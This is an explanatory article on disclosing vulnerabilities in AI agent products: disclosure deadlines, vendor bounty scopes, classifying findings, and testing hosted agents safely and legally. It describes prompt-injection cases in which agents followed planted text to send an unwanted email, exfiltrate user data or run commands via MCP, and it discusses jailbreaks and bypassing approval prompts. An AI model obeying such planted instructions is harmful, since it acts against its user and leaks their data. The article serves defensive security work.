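# Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI agent products: how to report a flaw, when to publish it, and what publication does to cooperation

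## What coordinated disclosure is and why AI agents strain it

Coordinated disclosure is the custom in computer security of reporting a product's flaw privately to the company behind it and publishing only after a fix or an announced deadline. The person who discovers the flaw, whatever their motive, is called the finder. The company that makes or runs the product is the vendor, and the period in which the two keep the flaw to themselves is the embargo. Many people still call this practice "responsible disclosure". The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American clearinghouse for reports of flaws, prefers "coordinated" because each party means something different by "responsible". Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* observes that vendors consider it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while finders object to vendors taking too long to produce one.

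Coordinated disclosure developed for software that people install and update on their own machines. Finders now apply it to AI agents, products in which a language model uses tools to take actions such as browsing, running code or sending mail, but it fits these products poorly.

### Who gains from secrecy

Keeping a flaw secret gives the vendor time to fix it and spares the vendor bad press. It also benefits users as long as no attacker knows about the flaw, but users lose the chance to protect themselves or buy a different product. If an attacker does know, secrecy helps the attacker, because nobody is watching for the attack. The finder gives up the credit that publication brings.

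Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, a newsletter on computer security, put these effects on a graph of danger against time. The danger is small while nobody knows of the flaw. It rises when someone discovers the flaw, rises again as word spreads, and jumps by orders of magnitude once someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it. A patch lowers the danger, though never to zero, because many users do not install it. Schneier called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". Advocates of secrecy try to keep the curve low, while advocates of publication accept a higher peak and try to shorten the curve by forcing a quick repair.

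CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* distinguishes telling nobody, telling only the vendor's customers, publishing some details and publishing all of them. Partial disclosure usually means withholding the proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can exploit the flaw, while giving users enough information to protect themselves. Full disclosure means publishing complete technical details without waiting for a fix.

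### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early years of networked computing, people who found flaws told vendors privately and did nothing more. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, showed how exposed the internet was. Schneier, in a 2000 newsletter excerpted by the University of Fribourg, recalls that the US defense research agency DARPA responded by funding the group that became CERT/CC. The group verified reports, alerted vendors and published details once a fix was available, so a vendor could avoid publication by never producing a fix. By Schneier's account, many flaws went unrepaired for years, and some vendors threatened the people who had found them. Frustrated finders began to post full details to public mailing lists, especially Bugtraq.

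In October 2000, CERT/CC told Bugtraq's readers that it would now publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). It made exceptions for active attacks and for repairs that required a change to a standard. The stated aim was to balance the public's need to know against vendors' need for time. Government Technology quoted one critic who objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days" but conceded that the center could hardly satisfy both camps. CERT/CC still follows the rule, and in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* it argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet, but that if no one publishes in a qualified way, finders feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

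The best statement of the vendors' case is *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), which the manager of Microsoft's security response center wrote a year later, after a run of destructive worms. Culp pointed out that five recent worms had all used flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and that some had reused the published code down to the file names. Administrators did not need those instructions, since they could install a patch without knowing how the attack worked. Publication had not frightened users into acting either, since few had applied the patches even though they had been available for as long as a year.

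Schneier replied that the flaws existed no matter who described them, and that vendors, including Microsoft, tended to dismiss a report as theoretical until someone produced working code. The two agreed on more than their tone suggests. Schneier also wanted vendors to have a few weeks' notice and thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use attack tools, and Culp wanted finders to publish, once a patch was ready, which products a flaw affected and what it could do. They disagreed about what to do when the vendor does nothing, and Culp gave no answer for that case in the essay.

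Such cases occurred. In 2002, according to Netragard's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure*, a member of a research group called SNOsoft posted an exploit for a Hewlett-Packard operating system after the company had left the flaw alone for many months. An HP vice president demanded its removal and mentioned fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison under US copyright law. SNOsoft made the threat public and HP withdrew it. (Netragard is a security firm whose own people founded SNOsoft, so this is one party's version.)

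Google adopted its deadline after a similar experience. According to Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Project Zero therefore set a limit of 90 days and enforced it, even against Apple and Microsoft. After protests, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. By July 2025, the team had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a patch. This is good evidence that vendors can meet a deadline, but weaker evidence that deadlines speed up repairs overall, because some vendors, as Project Zero acknowledges, prioritized its reports over other people's.

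International standards now describe the vendor's side of coordinated disclosure. Standard 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018) gives guidelines for receiving reports and publishing information about repairs. Standard 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019) covers how the company handles a report internally, starting with triage, the initial sorting of reports into valid, duplicate, out of scope and urgent. A working group has drafted a successor to 30111 that, judging by its title, will cover both handling and disclosure.

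Other arrangements developed around the standards. A bug bounty is a program that pays for accepted reports, often through a platform such as HackerOne. A safe harbor is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability, which lets scanners and security teams track it.

AI has recently begun to change disclosure deadlines for all software. When a model can find a flaw, other people's models can find it too, and an embargo protects users only while the flaw stays private. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced in November that Project Zero would cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the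 company would give vendors 30 days for serious flaws it reports to them and 45 for the rest, down from 90. Both changes concern AI as a finder of flaws, but AI agents raise different problems because they are the products that have the flaws.

### What an agent is, and how text can hijack it

An agent reads material from outside and acts with its user's authority. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that views pages, clicks and types just as its user would, which makes it a more valuable target. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* recounts an internal OpenAI test in which an automated attacker put an email containing hidden instructions in a user's inbox.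 The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent came upon the planted email while scanning the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

The weakness comes from the way language models work. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a stranger types into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop that attack completely by sending the stranger's text through a channel that the database never treats as a command. A language model has no such channel, because it predicts what comes next from a single stream of text in which the user's request and the contents of a web page have the same standing. Vendors disagree about whether a successful prompt injection counts as a vulnerability.

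### Where agents depart from patched software

Many agents are hosted services that run on the vendor's machines, so only the vendor can fix them. A repair reaches every user at once, so publishing the flaw afterwards doesn't expose users who are slow to patch, like those hit by the worms of 2001. Before the repair, users have no patch to install and can do little except turn the feature off. The vendor may also make a silent fix, without telling users that a flaw existed, and outsiders will struggle to detect it. Silvanovich writes that deciding whether a bug is fixed has always been hard, particularly for code that the vendor neither ships to users nor makes public. According to CERT/CC's guidance, operators can repair cloud services in place, and flaws in these services become public less often.

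Model behavior also varies from run to run. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) observe in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that this makes AI flaws harder to classify, report and repair. For example, suppose that a planted instruction works on one attempt in five, independently each time. A vendor who tries it three times during triage has about an even chance of seeing nothing (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) and may reject a sound report. If the vendor later announces a fix that changed nothing, a finder who retests ten times has about a one-in-nine chance of seeing the attack fail every time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A proof of concept often settles a dispute about a flaw in ordinary software, but for an AI agent it yields a success rate, and the parties can disagree about what rate matters.

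Some of these weaknesses can be reduced without ever going away. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). The NCSC advises companies to treat it as a residual risk and manage it through careful design, which, The Record adds, might mean limiting what people use these systems for. An embargo that lasts until "the vendor has fixed it" has a clear end only if the flaw can be removed completely. A vendor can block one attack within days but leave the underlying weakness in place, so a published account of the blocked attack may still help someone build the next. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic about jailbreaks, the related techniques people use to get around a model's safeguards against misuse. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they dispute Google's position that such repairs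 need long-term effort, and say that some defenses can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples.

Finally, one agent may combine a model from one company, a browser from another and connectors from several more. The connectors often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by Anthropic for connecting AI models to tools and data. When a model follows instructions planted in text from a connector and the browser carries them out, any of the three companies could have prevented the harm, and each can blame the others. The same weakness may also appear in competing products. Fortune reports that research by the browser company Brave concluded that all AI-powered browsers are open to attacks like these. A finder who tells only one vendor leaves the other vendors' users unprotected, and a vendor that publishes first exposes its competitors' customers. Older software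 had shared components too, and coordinators such as CERT/CC exist partly for that reason. Carnegie Mellon University describes a new tool, FLARE-AI, that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, whose experts can then arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators.

It is still unclear how much disclosure procedures need to change for AI agents. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a separate process for flaws in machine learning. Others hold that existing rules are enough, because a leak of private data should be handled as a leak whatever mechanism caused it. Many vendors have not yet chosen an approach. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no channel for reports and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies.

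### The dispute over publication

One side holds that publishing a working attack on a live product endangers the people who use it. Culp's argument has, if anything, grown stronger. Project Zero has long defended publishing its reports by arguing that turning one into a usable attack takes substantial further work, so publication adds little to what a capable attacker could already do. Much of that defense does not apply to prompt injection, where the proof of concept may be a few sentences that anyone can copy. Project Zero acknowledges that attackers willing to use published flaws prefer those that need little further development.

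The same side fears that publication will damage cooperation. Culp warned that if openness about flaws leads to their exploitation, vendors will find other ways to protect their customers. CERT/CC's *Principles of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* makes a milder version of the point when it advises avoiding surprises, which tend to make a tense negotiation worse. It also asks vendors to presume that whoever reports a flaw means well, which a vendor will find harder if it first learns of the flaw from the press.

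The other side answers that private reporting lets companies hide risks that buyers need to know about. Schneier argued that people who choose a product without knowing its flaws are making security decisions with substandard data. This argument, too, is stronger for agents, because a customer who cannot repair a hosted service can still decide whether to connect it to their company's mail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both test models and have reported flaws to developers, quote the terms of an Anthropic jailbreak bounty program that forbid participants to discuss even resolved findings without consent. They think such terms protect companies' reputations more than public safety. But they also think it is unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before the vendor has fixed it. They propose that finders keep the prompts and harmful outputs confidential and publish a general account after a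 fix or a set period.

That proposal narrows the dispute but leaves open how long to wait when a weakness will never be fully fixed, and how general an account can be before the vendor can call it theoretical. The harm from publishing is easier to count than the harm from silence. Attackers who use a published exploit leave traces, as the worms of 2001 did when they carried copied file names. CERT/CC notes that data on the outcomes of non-disclosure are scarce because the flaws stay out of public view. Judging only by known incidents therefore tends to make secrecy look safer than it is.

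## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability

A finder who has made an agent misbehave has to work out what kind of problem it is, because that determines whom to tell and whether there is a fix to wait for. In ordinary software, the specification usually settles this. For example, a login page that lets people in without valid credentials is broken. But an AI feature often has no specification beyond responding helpfully to whatever the user types. Someone who gets an unhelpful response may only have noticed something the model has always done, and it may not happen on a second attempt, according to tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026). Vendors have to judge more and more of these reports. The same article cites HackerOne figures for 2025 that show a 540 percent rise in prompt injection findings.

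### Sorting the finding

The first consideration is whether the flaw harms someone other than the tester, for example by leaking data from another person's account or running a command on a machine without its owner's approval. If the tester has only got a chatbot to say something its maker forbids, the finding is a jailbreak or a content problem, and many vendors want those reported through a separate address or form.

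The finder then traces the path from the text an attacker controls to the harm, and identifies who could change each step and how. Suppose an assistant reads an incoming email, follows an instruction in it, gathers the user's files and sends them to an outside address. Following the instruction is a weakness of the model that nobody knows how to remove completely. But ordinary code lets the assistant send files anywhere without asking, and a programmer could change that code this week. The finding therefore includes a fixable bug, even though the attack begins with a prompt injection.

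A bug is fixable here if someone can name a change that prevents the harm no matter how the attacker words the text. A fixable bug calls for the conventional treatment, which is to report it privately to whoever owns the code and publish nothing until it is fixed or the deadline passes.

If the harm stops only when the model refuses to obey the planted text, the flaw is a weakness of the model. The finder can check this by rewording the text several times and recording how often each version works. A private report is still worthwhile, since the vendor can often lower the success rate or limit what the agent may do. But the report should include a publication date, because a complete fix may never come. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* draw a related distinction between a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, and an "abuse risk", which is often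 inherent to a feature the company wants to keep and calls for protection against exploitation at scale.

Sometimes the product did what its vendor intended. The documentation may show this, and if it doesn't, the finder can ask. One private report is worth sending even when the answer looks obvious, because a vendor can make a risky design choice without noticing. Once the vendor replies that it intends the behavior and will keep it, further secrecy doesn't help its users, because no fix is coming. Other companies that built on the design may still have bugs they can fix, and each of those bugs needs its own private report.

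The remaining possibility is that a customer set the product up badly. If the harm disappears on a fresh installation with the recommended settings, the finder should tell the customer first, since only the customer can fix the problem. If hundreds of customers have made the same mistake, the finder should also tell the vendor, because the default settings or the instructions are probably at fault. Finders should be somewhat suspicious when a vendor proposes this explanation, because it makes customers responsible for the repair. Lovable, which makes an AI tool for building apps, has argued that customers are responsible for protecting their own apps' data.

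### Prompt injections as malware samples

Michael Bargury, a security researcher, disputes that a successful prompt injection deserves a private report. His April 2025 mbgsec essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, notes that security teams at rival companies already share information through one set of channels for vulnerabilities, such as the CVE system, and another for malware, such as VirusTotal, where people pool suspicious files. When prompt injection appeared, vendors treated it as a vulnerability and asked finders to report each success privately. Bargury thinks they should have treated it like malware instead.

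Bargury argues that blocking a particular prompt does little for users, because another that works will turn up, often the same day. Announcing a fix then does harm, because defenders relax. An attacker who takes control of an agent can use it to do anything it could do for its user, so the risk depends on how much power the vendor decided to give it. Bargury calls this a tradeoff and a design choice. Customers can't judge the tradeoff without seeing vivid examples of what goes wrong, and he doubts that vendors will hold back powerful features unless the public is watching.

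Bargury compares individual prompts to malware, which he considers an inherent risk of any general-purpose operating system. People share each new malware variant as fast as they can so that everyone can defend against it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a patch. He would treat prompts the same way and keep private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture, where the vendor may have made a mistake it can correct.

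The opposing position, which Piao and colleagues call the outcome-oriented perspective, is that leaked data is a vulnerability however it leaked. On this view, the vendor owes the finder the same response as for any other leak.

The two positions often agree about what to do, as a case involving Anthropic's model Claude shows. Security researcher Johann Rehberger found that planted text could make Claude's code-running tool upload a user's private data to Rehberger's Anthropic account. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic now treats such flaws as reportable. The planted text was one of countless texts that might have worked, and in Bargury's terms it was a malware sample. The data left by a route that was part of the architecture. Anthropic could restrict that route without making Claude immune to planted text, so both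 Bargury and a defender of the outcome-based view would have Rehberger report it privately.

They differ when closing the route would remove the feature. An email agent has to be able to send email, so if planted text makes it send the wrong email, there may be no architectural mistake to correct. Bargury would publish such an example at once, but the comparison with malware only weakly supports doing so. As he notes, people usually share a malware sample's hash publicly, a short fingerprint that lets a scanner recognize the file but doesn't let anyone run it. A prompt has no useful equivalent, because changing a few words changes the fingerprint, and publishing the prompt means publishing the working attack. Most shared malware also comes from attacks already under way, whereas a finder's demonstration may be new to attackers. And when malware infects a computer without any action by its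 owner, it usually exploits a vulnerability, and people do report those privately.

Users of a hosted agent can do little with a published prompt, because they can't add a filter to the vendor's model. Antivirus companies, by contrast, can add a new malware sample to products that run on customers' own machines.

Bargury's argument is stronger as a case for limiting secrecy. A finder who rewords a publicly known attack without producing a new consequence has little reason to accept an embargo, and a vendor that has blocked one wording shouldn't announce that it has fixed prompt injection. The outcome-based view doesn't help a finder decide how long to wait before publishing, because a leak that depends on the model following an attacker's instructions can recur after the vendor closes the report. A finder can reasonably use the outcome to decide whether to report privately and the mechanism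 to decide how long to stay silent.

### What vendors' policies accept

A finder's classification matters little if the vendor won't accept the report. The broadest evidence on what vendors accept comes from a 2025 study by Piao and colleagues, revised in January 2026. They drew 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of products in nine AI-related categories. For each company, they searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, which websites use to post security contacts. They found policies or contact notices for 168 companies, and the other 96 (36 percent) had no reporting channel. Only 48 companies (18 percent of the full sample) mentioned AI risks.

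The researchers then divided what those 48 companies had written about AI into 422 passages and assigned themes to each. Two of them independently coded a random sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.82), and one researcher coded the rest. They also compared archived versions of the policies and counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025.

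They report that prompt injection is in scope 71 percent of the time and jailbreaking 27 percent, but these percentages cover only the few policies that take a position. Prompt injection is mentioned in 14 policies and accepted in 10 of them, and jailbreaking is mentioned in 11 and accepted in 3. Fewer than one in twenty-five of all 264 vendors explicitly accept prompt injection.

Vendors were much more likely to put a flaw in scope when they defined it by its result. Violations of a security goal, such as unauthorized access to data, were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions, while hallucination, where a model states something false, was in scope in one of seven. These numbers are small too, but they suggest that many vendors already follow the outcome-based view in practice. The reasons vendors gave for exclusions also fit this view. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said they expected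 the behavior from the model, five said the problem could not be reproduced consistently, and two said they could not patch it.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain how they judge them. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, fold AI into their existing rules with little explanation. The other eight direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
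- **Silent (115 vendors).** These accept reports in general, but have not updated their policies to address AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** The label suggests refusal, but 96 of these are the companies with no reporting channel at all. Only seven explicitly turn AI reports away.

A vendor may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had no rule on AI flaws, yet it patched one in which a prompt injection led its agent to run arbitrary code. The researchers say that vendors may accept AI flaws under general terms, and that their method cannot detect private bounty programs or internal testing. They also warn that the companies on Gartner's lists may not represent smaller vendors that build on other companies' models. The study is therefore good evidence of what a finder can learn before reporting, but much weaker evidence of how vendors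 handle reports.

It is also out of date, because the policies it covers run only to August 2025. At that time, OpenAI was in the group that sent AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI has since begun paying for reports of some of these issues.

### The rules at four large vendors

OpenAI's first bounty program, in 2023, refused submissions about "the content of model prompts and responses", TechTarget reported. The rules OpenAI (2026) announced in March are much broader and cover third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program includes flaws in connectors and MCP integrations and pays up to $7,500. It still excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for particular kinds of harm.

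OpenAI accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This screens out flukes, but a less reliable attack can still do a great deal of damage. If an attack succeeds on 30 percent of attempts, each independent of the others, an attacker who sends ten emails has a 97 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). Ten trials are also too few to show reliably whether an attack near the threshold meets it, because one that truly works 40 percent of the time will succeed in five or more of them about 37 percent of the time. OpenAI considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case, when they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. A finder whose attack is unreliable therefore has a better chance if the report names a specific fix.

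Google seems to reward reports of prompt injection only when the injection causes harm, such as an unauthorized action or data theft. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a reward program for AI flaws in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that it excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. But Google's own examples of qualifying flaws, as listed in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The categories in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* support this reading, since they include "rogue actions" and the theft of sensitive data. Two Google managers quoted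 in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear" under the earlier program.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program. They typically affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same is difficult. This second problem is close to Bargury's point about prompts. A program that rewards the first reporter cannot work if every rewording counts as a new discovery.

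Microsoft has the most explicit scale, which rates a prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do. A flaw is Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click on something. Getting a service to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions its operator gives the model, does not count as a vulnerability. According to an earlier Microsoft bounty page, from late 2024, injections that affect only the attacker typically earn no bounty.

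Anthropic's published rules leave more to interpretation. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025 excluded adversarial testing of its models and sent jailbreaks to a separate address. The bounty rules it posted on HackerOne in May 2026 cover infrastructure and code. They exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which again go to an email address, and do not mention prompt injection by name. A finder must therefore decide whether a hijacked agent is a flaw in code or an issue with model responses. Anthropic has accepted reports of data leaks like Rehberger's, which suggests that an injection with a clear security consequence counts as a flaw in code.

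Anthropic's rules are clearer about which risks users accept. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability and holds whoever turned the mode on responsible. In its documentation, it also makes users responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. Anthropic does accept reports of ways to bypass the approval prompt, but warns that it may close them as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. It may also pay $100 for a report about a design choice if the report leads it to document a risk.

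All four companies are therefore more likely to accept a report that begins with the victim's loss than one that begins with a clever prompt. A bounty program's scope lists what the company will pay for, not everything that is dangerous. Google, for example, encourages finders to report the content problems it excludes from rewards.

### The dispute over MCP

Nearly all of these difficulties arose in one 2026 investigation. An application that uses MCP reaches each tool through a small program called a server. In the stdio arrangement, the application starts the server on its own machine by running a command specified in its configuration. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes products that let an outsider influence that command, and so run commands on someone else's computer. In some products, an outsider could do this through a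 web interface that required no login. In Windsurf, an AI code editor, an outsider could do it through a prompt injection that needed no action from the user.

OX, a company that sells security software, contacted Anthropic on January 7, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. Anthropic replied that running a command was an explicit part of how stdio servers work, and that "this design does represent a secure default". After the first report, Anthropic changed its security documentation to recommend caution with stdio adapters but did not change the code. OX proposed changes to the protocol several times, and Anthropic declined them, calling the behavior "expected". OX then told Anthropic it intended to publish, and Anthropic did not object. OX published its report on April 15, 98 days after first contact.

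OX had meanwhile sent more than 30 reports to projects built on MCP. Its post lists ten affected products with nine distinct CVE numbers, one of which appears twice. According to OX, three of the products (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) had patches, one carried a warning, and the other six had only been reported.

The first argument for Anthropic is that an application using stdio to talk to a local server has to start that server somehow. Penligent, a security vendor, argues that this launch is not itself the vulnerability. It is safe when developers have reviewed a fixed command and dangerous when a product accepts a raw command from outside. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, which disputes the argument, the security firm ARMO similarly defended stdio as no more dangerous than installing a package of other people's code, which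 programmers do every day.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy rests on the same reasoning. A malicious server can already run code because someone started it, and the project states that its stdio transport "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine the programs it starts. This part of the policy covers hostile servers and clients, but in OX's cases an outsider chose what the application would launch. For those cases, Anthropic also argued that developers are responsible for checking outside input. Other maintainers answered OX similarly. LangChain, which makes a framework for building AI applications, put the responsibility on application authors, and Cursor pointed out that users must approve changes to the configuration.

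The patches are the best evidence for Anthropic's position. Three products fixed their flaws without any change to the protocol, so at least those flaws were bugs in the products. The application's developers are also better placed than Anthropic to know whether a command came from a trusted colleague or a stranger on the internet.

OX countered that so many teams made the same mistake because the official software development kits made it easy. "Developers are not security engineers", its researchers said in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, and nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to discover and contain the risk independently. The flyingpenguin author, who is hostile to Anthropic and promotes his own competing design, gives the example of Flowise. Its developers had filtered the commands their product would accept, as Anthropic recommends,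 but OX still got past the filter. A change in the official kits would also have reached every product that adopted the new version, whereas OX had to approach projects one at a time.

OX's proposed remedies vary in strength. One was a list of permitted commands, but the Flowise case counts against it, as does OX's own table, which records that attackers could bypass just such a list in a product called Upsonic. A stricter proposal would let applications launch only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares in advance what may run. That would remove the outsider's freedom to compose a command, at the cost of flexibility that some developers want. The mildest would require developers to switch on a plainly labeled dangerous mode before using commands that change while the program runs. It would break some existing products until their developers updated them, but it would take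 no capability away, and the argument that developers are responsible for their input doesn't count against asking them to make the choice knowingly. (The fourth proposal concerned signed security declarations in the marketplaces that distribute MCP servers.)

OX's headline figure of 150 million counts downloads, not vulnerable machines. The flyingpenguin article gives 73 million for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to roughly that total. Since the last two depend on the first, one installation can count twice. OX identified 7,374 exposed servers, and its figure of 200,000 is an estimate. Operators also caused some of the exposure. Of the exposed servers, 915 ran LangFlow, which was meant to run locally and not on the public internet, according to an objection the article raises.

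The OX findings therefore fall into several categories. Stdio runs any command it is given by design, and Anthropic documents and defends that choice. The products that passed outsiders' text to stdio had fixable bugs, the LangFlow operators had made a configuration mistake, and Windsurf's case also depended on a model following planted instructions. A company can be wrong to keep a design choice, and the repeated failures are a good reason for Anthropic to reconsider this one, but they don't make it the same kind of flaw as the one LiteLLM patched. Similarly, when someone combines a flaw in Windows with by-design behavior to achieve something worse, Microsoft rates the flaw by the worse result but doesn't reclassify the design.

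The separate categories meant separate disclosure timelines. After Anthropic's reply, OX had no repair from Anthropic to wait for, so it had little reason to stay silent about the design. Waiting could still have helped users of the seven products without a listed patch, because their vendors could still have fixed something, and attackers could learn where to look from a public account of the shared pattern.

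## Testing a live service: law, safe harbor and confidentiality terms

A finder can test ordinary software on their own computer, where a mistake harms nobody else, but testing a hosted agent means using the vendor's computers, which also hold other customers' mail and files. How the finder runs the test affects their legal position and whether readers trust what they publish.

### Keeping a test harmless

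The safest method is for the finder to play both attacker and victim. The finder opens two accounts, fills one with invented documents, and sends the hostile text to it from the other. If the attack works, a document moves between the finder's own accounts and nobody loses anything. Each document should contain a random string that appears nowhere else. Language models sometimes make up plausible data, so the string is needed to prove that a document actually left the account.

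A finder who puts hostile text on a public web page may hijack strangers' agents that visit it. The page should therefore have an address that nobody else knows, and the finder should take it down when the test ends.

When a flaw exposes other people's records, the finder can prove the leak by using two accounts of their own. Opening a stranger's record invades that person's privacy. It may also cause legal trouble for the vendor, since HackerOne notes that some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable data breach. It also undermines a later article, because the vendor can truthfully reply that the author is the only person known to have taken customers' data. If a stranger's record turns up by accident, the finder should stop, note what kind of record it was, delete the copy and include all of this in the report.

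Writing to a live system is usually worse than reading from it, because the damage may outlast the test. Testers can easily do it by accident with an agent, because agents send, edit and delete things as part of their work. Before starting, the finder should disconnect every tool that can reach something they don't own, and pick a demonstration that changes as little as possible, such as creating an empty file. If the finder writes to a live site, as staff of the AI coding company Replit once did, the vendor can discuss that incident instead of its own flaw.

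Finders should also stop once they have shown the flaw. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which permits only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists and expects finders not to exfiltrate or delete data. Read literally, this could rule out the usual demonstration of a prompt injection, in which data leaves an account. Presumably the rule doesn't cover fake data that finders create themselves, but a cautious finder will ask Anthropic first.

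A finder can usually stop early and still measure how often an attack works, which vendors such as OpenAI want to know, by limiting how far the attack goes rather than how many times it runs. Repeating an attack twenty times against one's own account harms nobody, but looking even once at what else the hijacked agent can reach could harm someone.

The finder should set the number of attempts before testing and report all of them. Suppose an attack works 40 percent of the time, and the finder stops as soon as at least half of the attempts so far have succeeded, which is OpenAI's threshold. The finder has an 80 percent chance of eventually reaching that threshold (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.8, where 0.4 is the chance that the first attempt succeeds and ⅔ is the chance that successes eventually equal failures if it doesn't). The published rate would then be too high, and a vendor that ran its own trials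 would have reason to distrust the rest of the report.

A log matters more for a hosted agent than for ordinary software, because the vendor can change the product overnight and the finder cannot go back to the old version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers need to repair a flaw: the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. The finder should record these along with the time and outcome of every attempt, and keep a copy outside the account in case the vendor suspends it. A complete log also helps the finder answer an accusation of intrusion, because it shows what the finder did not access.

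Saving evidence can itself be a crime if the material is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, because the law may ignore the finder's intentions. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. Anyone whose tests might produce such material needs legal advice before they start.

### What US law allows

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or beyond the access one has. In 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under it. Research qualifies if the finder accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, did so in a way designed to avoid harm, and used the results primarily to make such products or their users safer. Extortion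 does not qualify, even if the finder calls it research.

Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for a federal charge. The department focuses on people who knowingly access accounts or data without permission, and gives the example of someone who is allowed to use one email account but reads other users' mail. Testing between the finder's own accounts is therefore much safer than a test that reaches someone else's account.

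The policy gives finders limited protection. Krebs on Security (2022) reported legal experts' warnings that a defendant cannot use it as a defense in court and that it does not prevent civil suits, which a vendor could bring. States also have their own computer-crime laws.

The policy concerns security flaws, so it is also unclear how much AI testing it covers. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop in early 2026 that its language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI but had not yet received any. An agent that leaks files when it reads a planted email is easy to describe as having a security flaw, but a chatbot that produces forbidden text may not have one. How the finder classifies the problem can therefore affect their legal risk as well as whom they tell.

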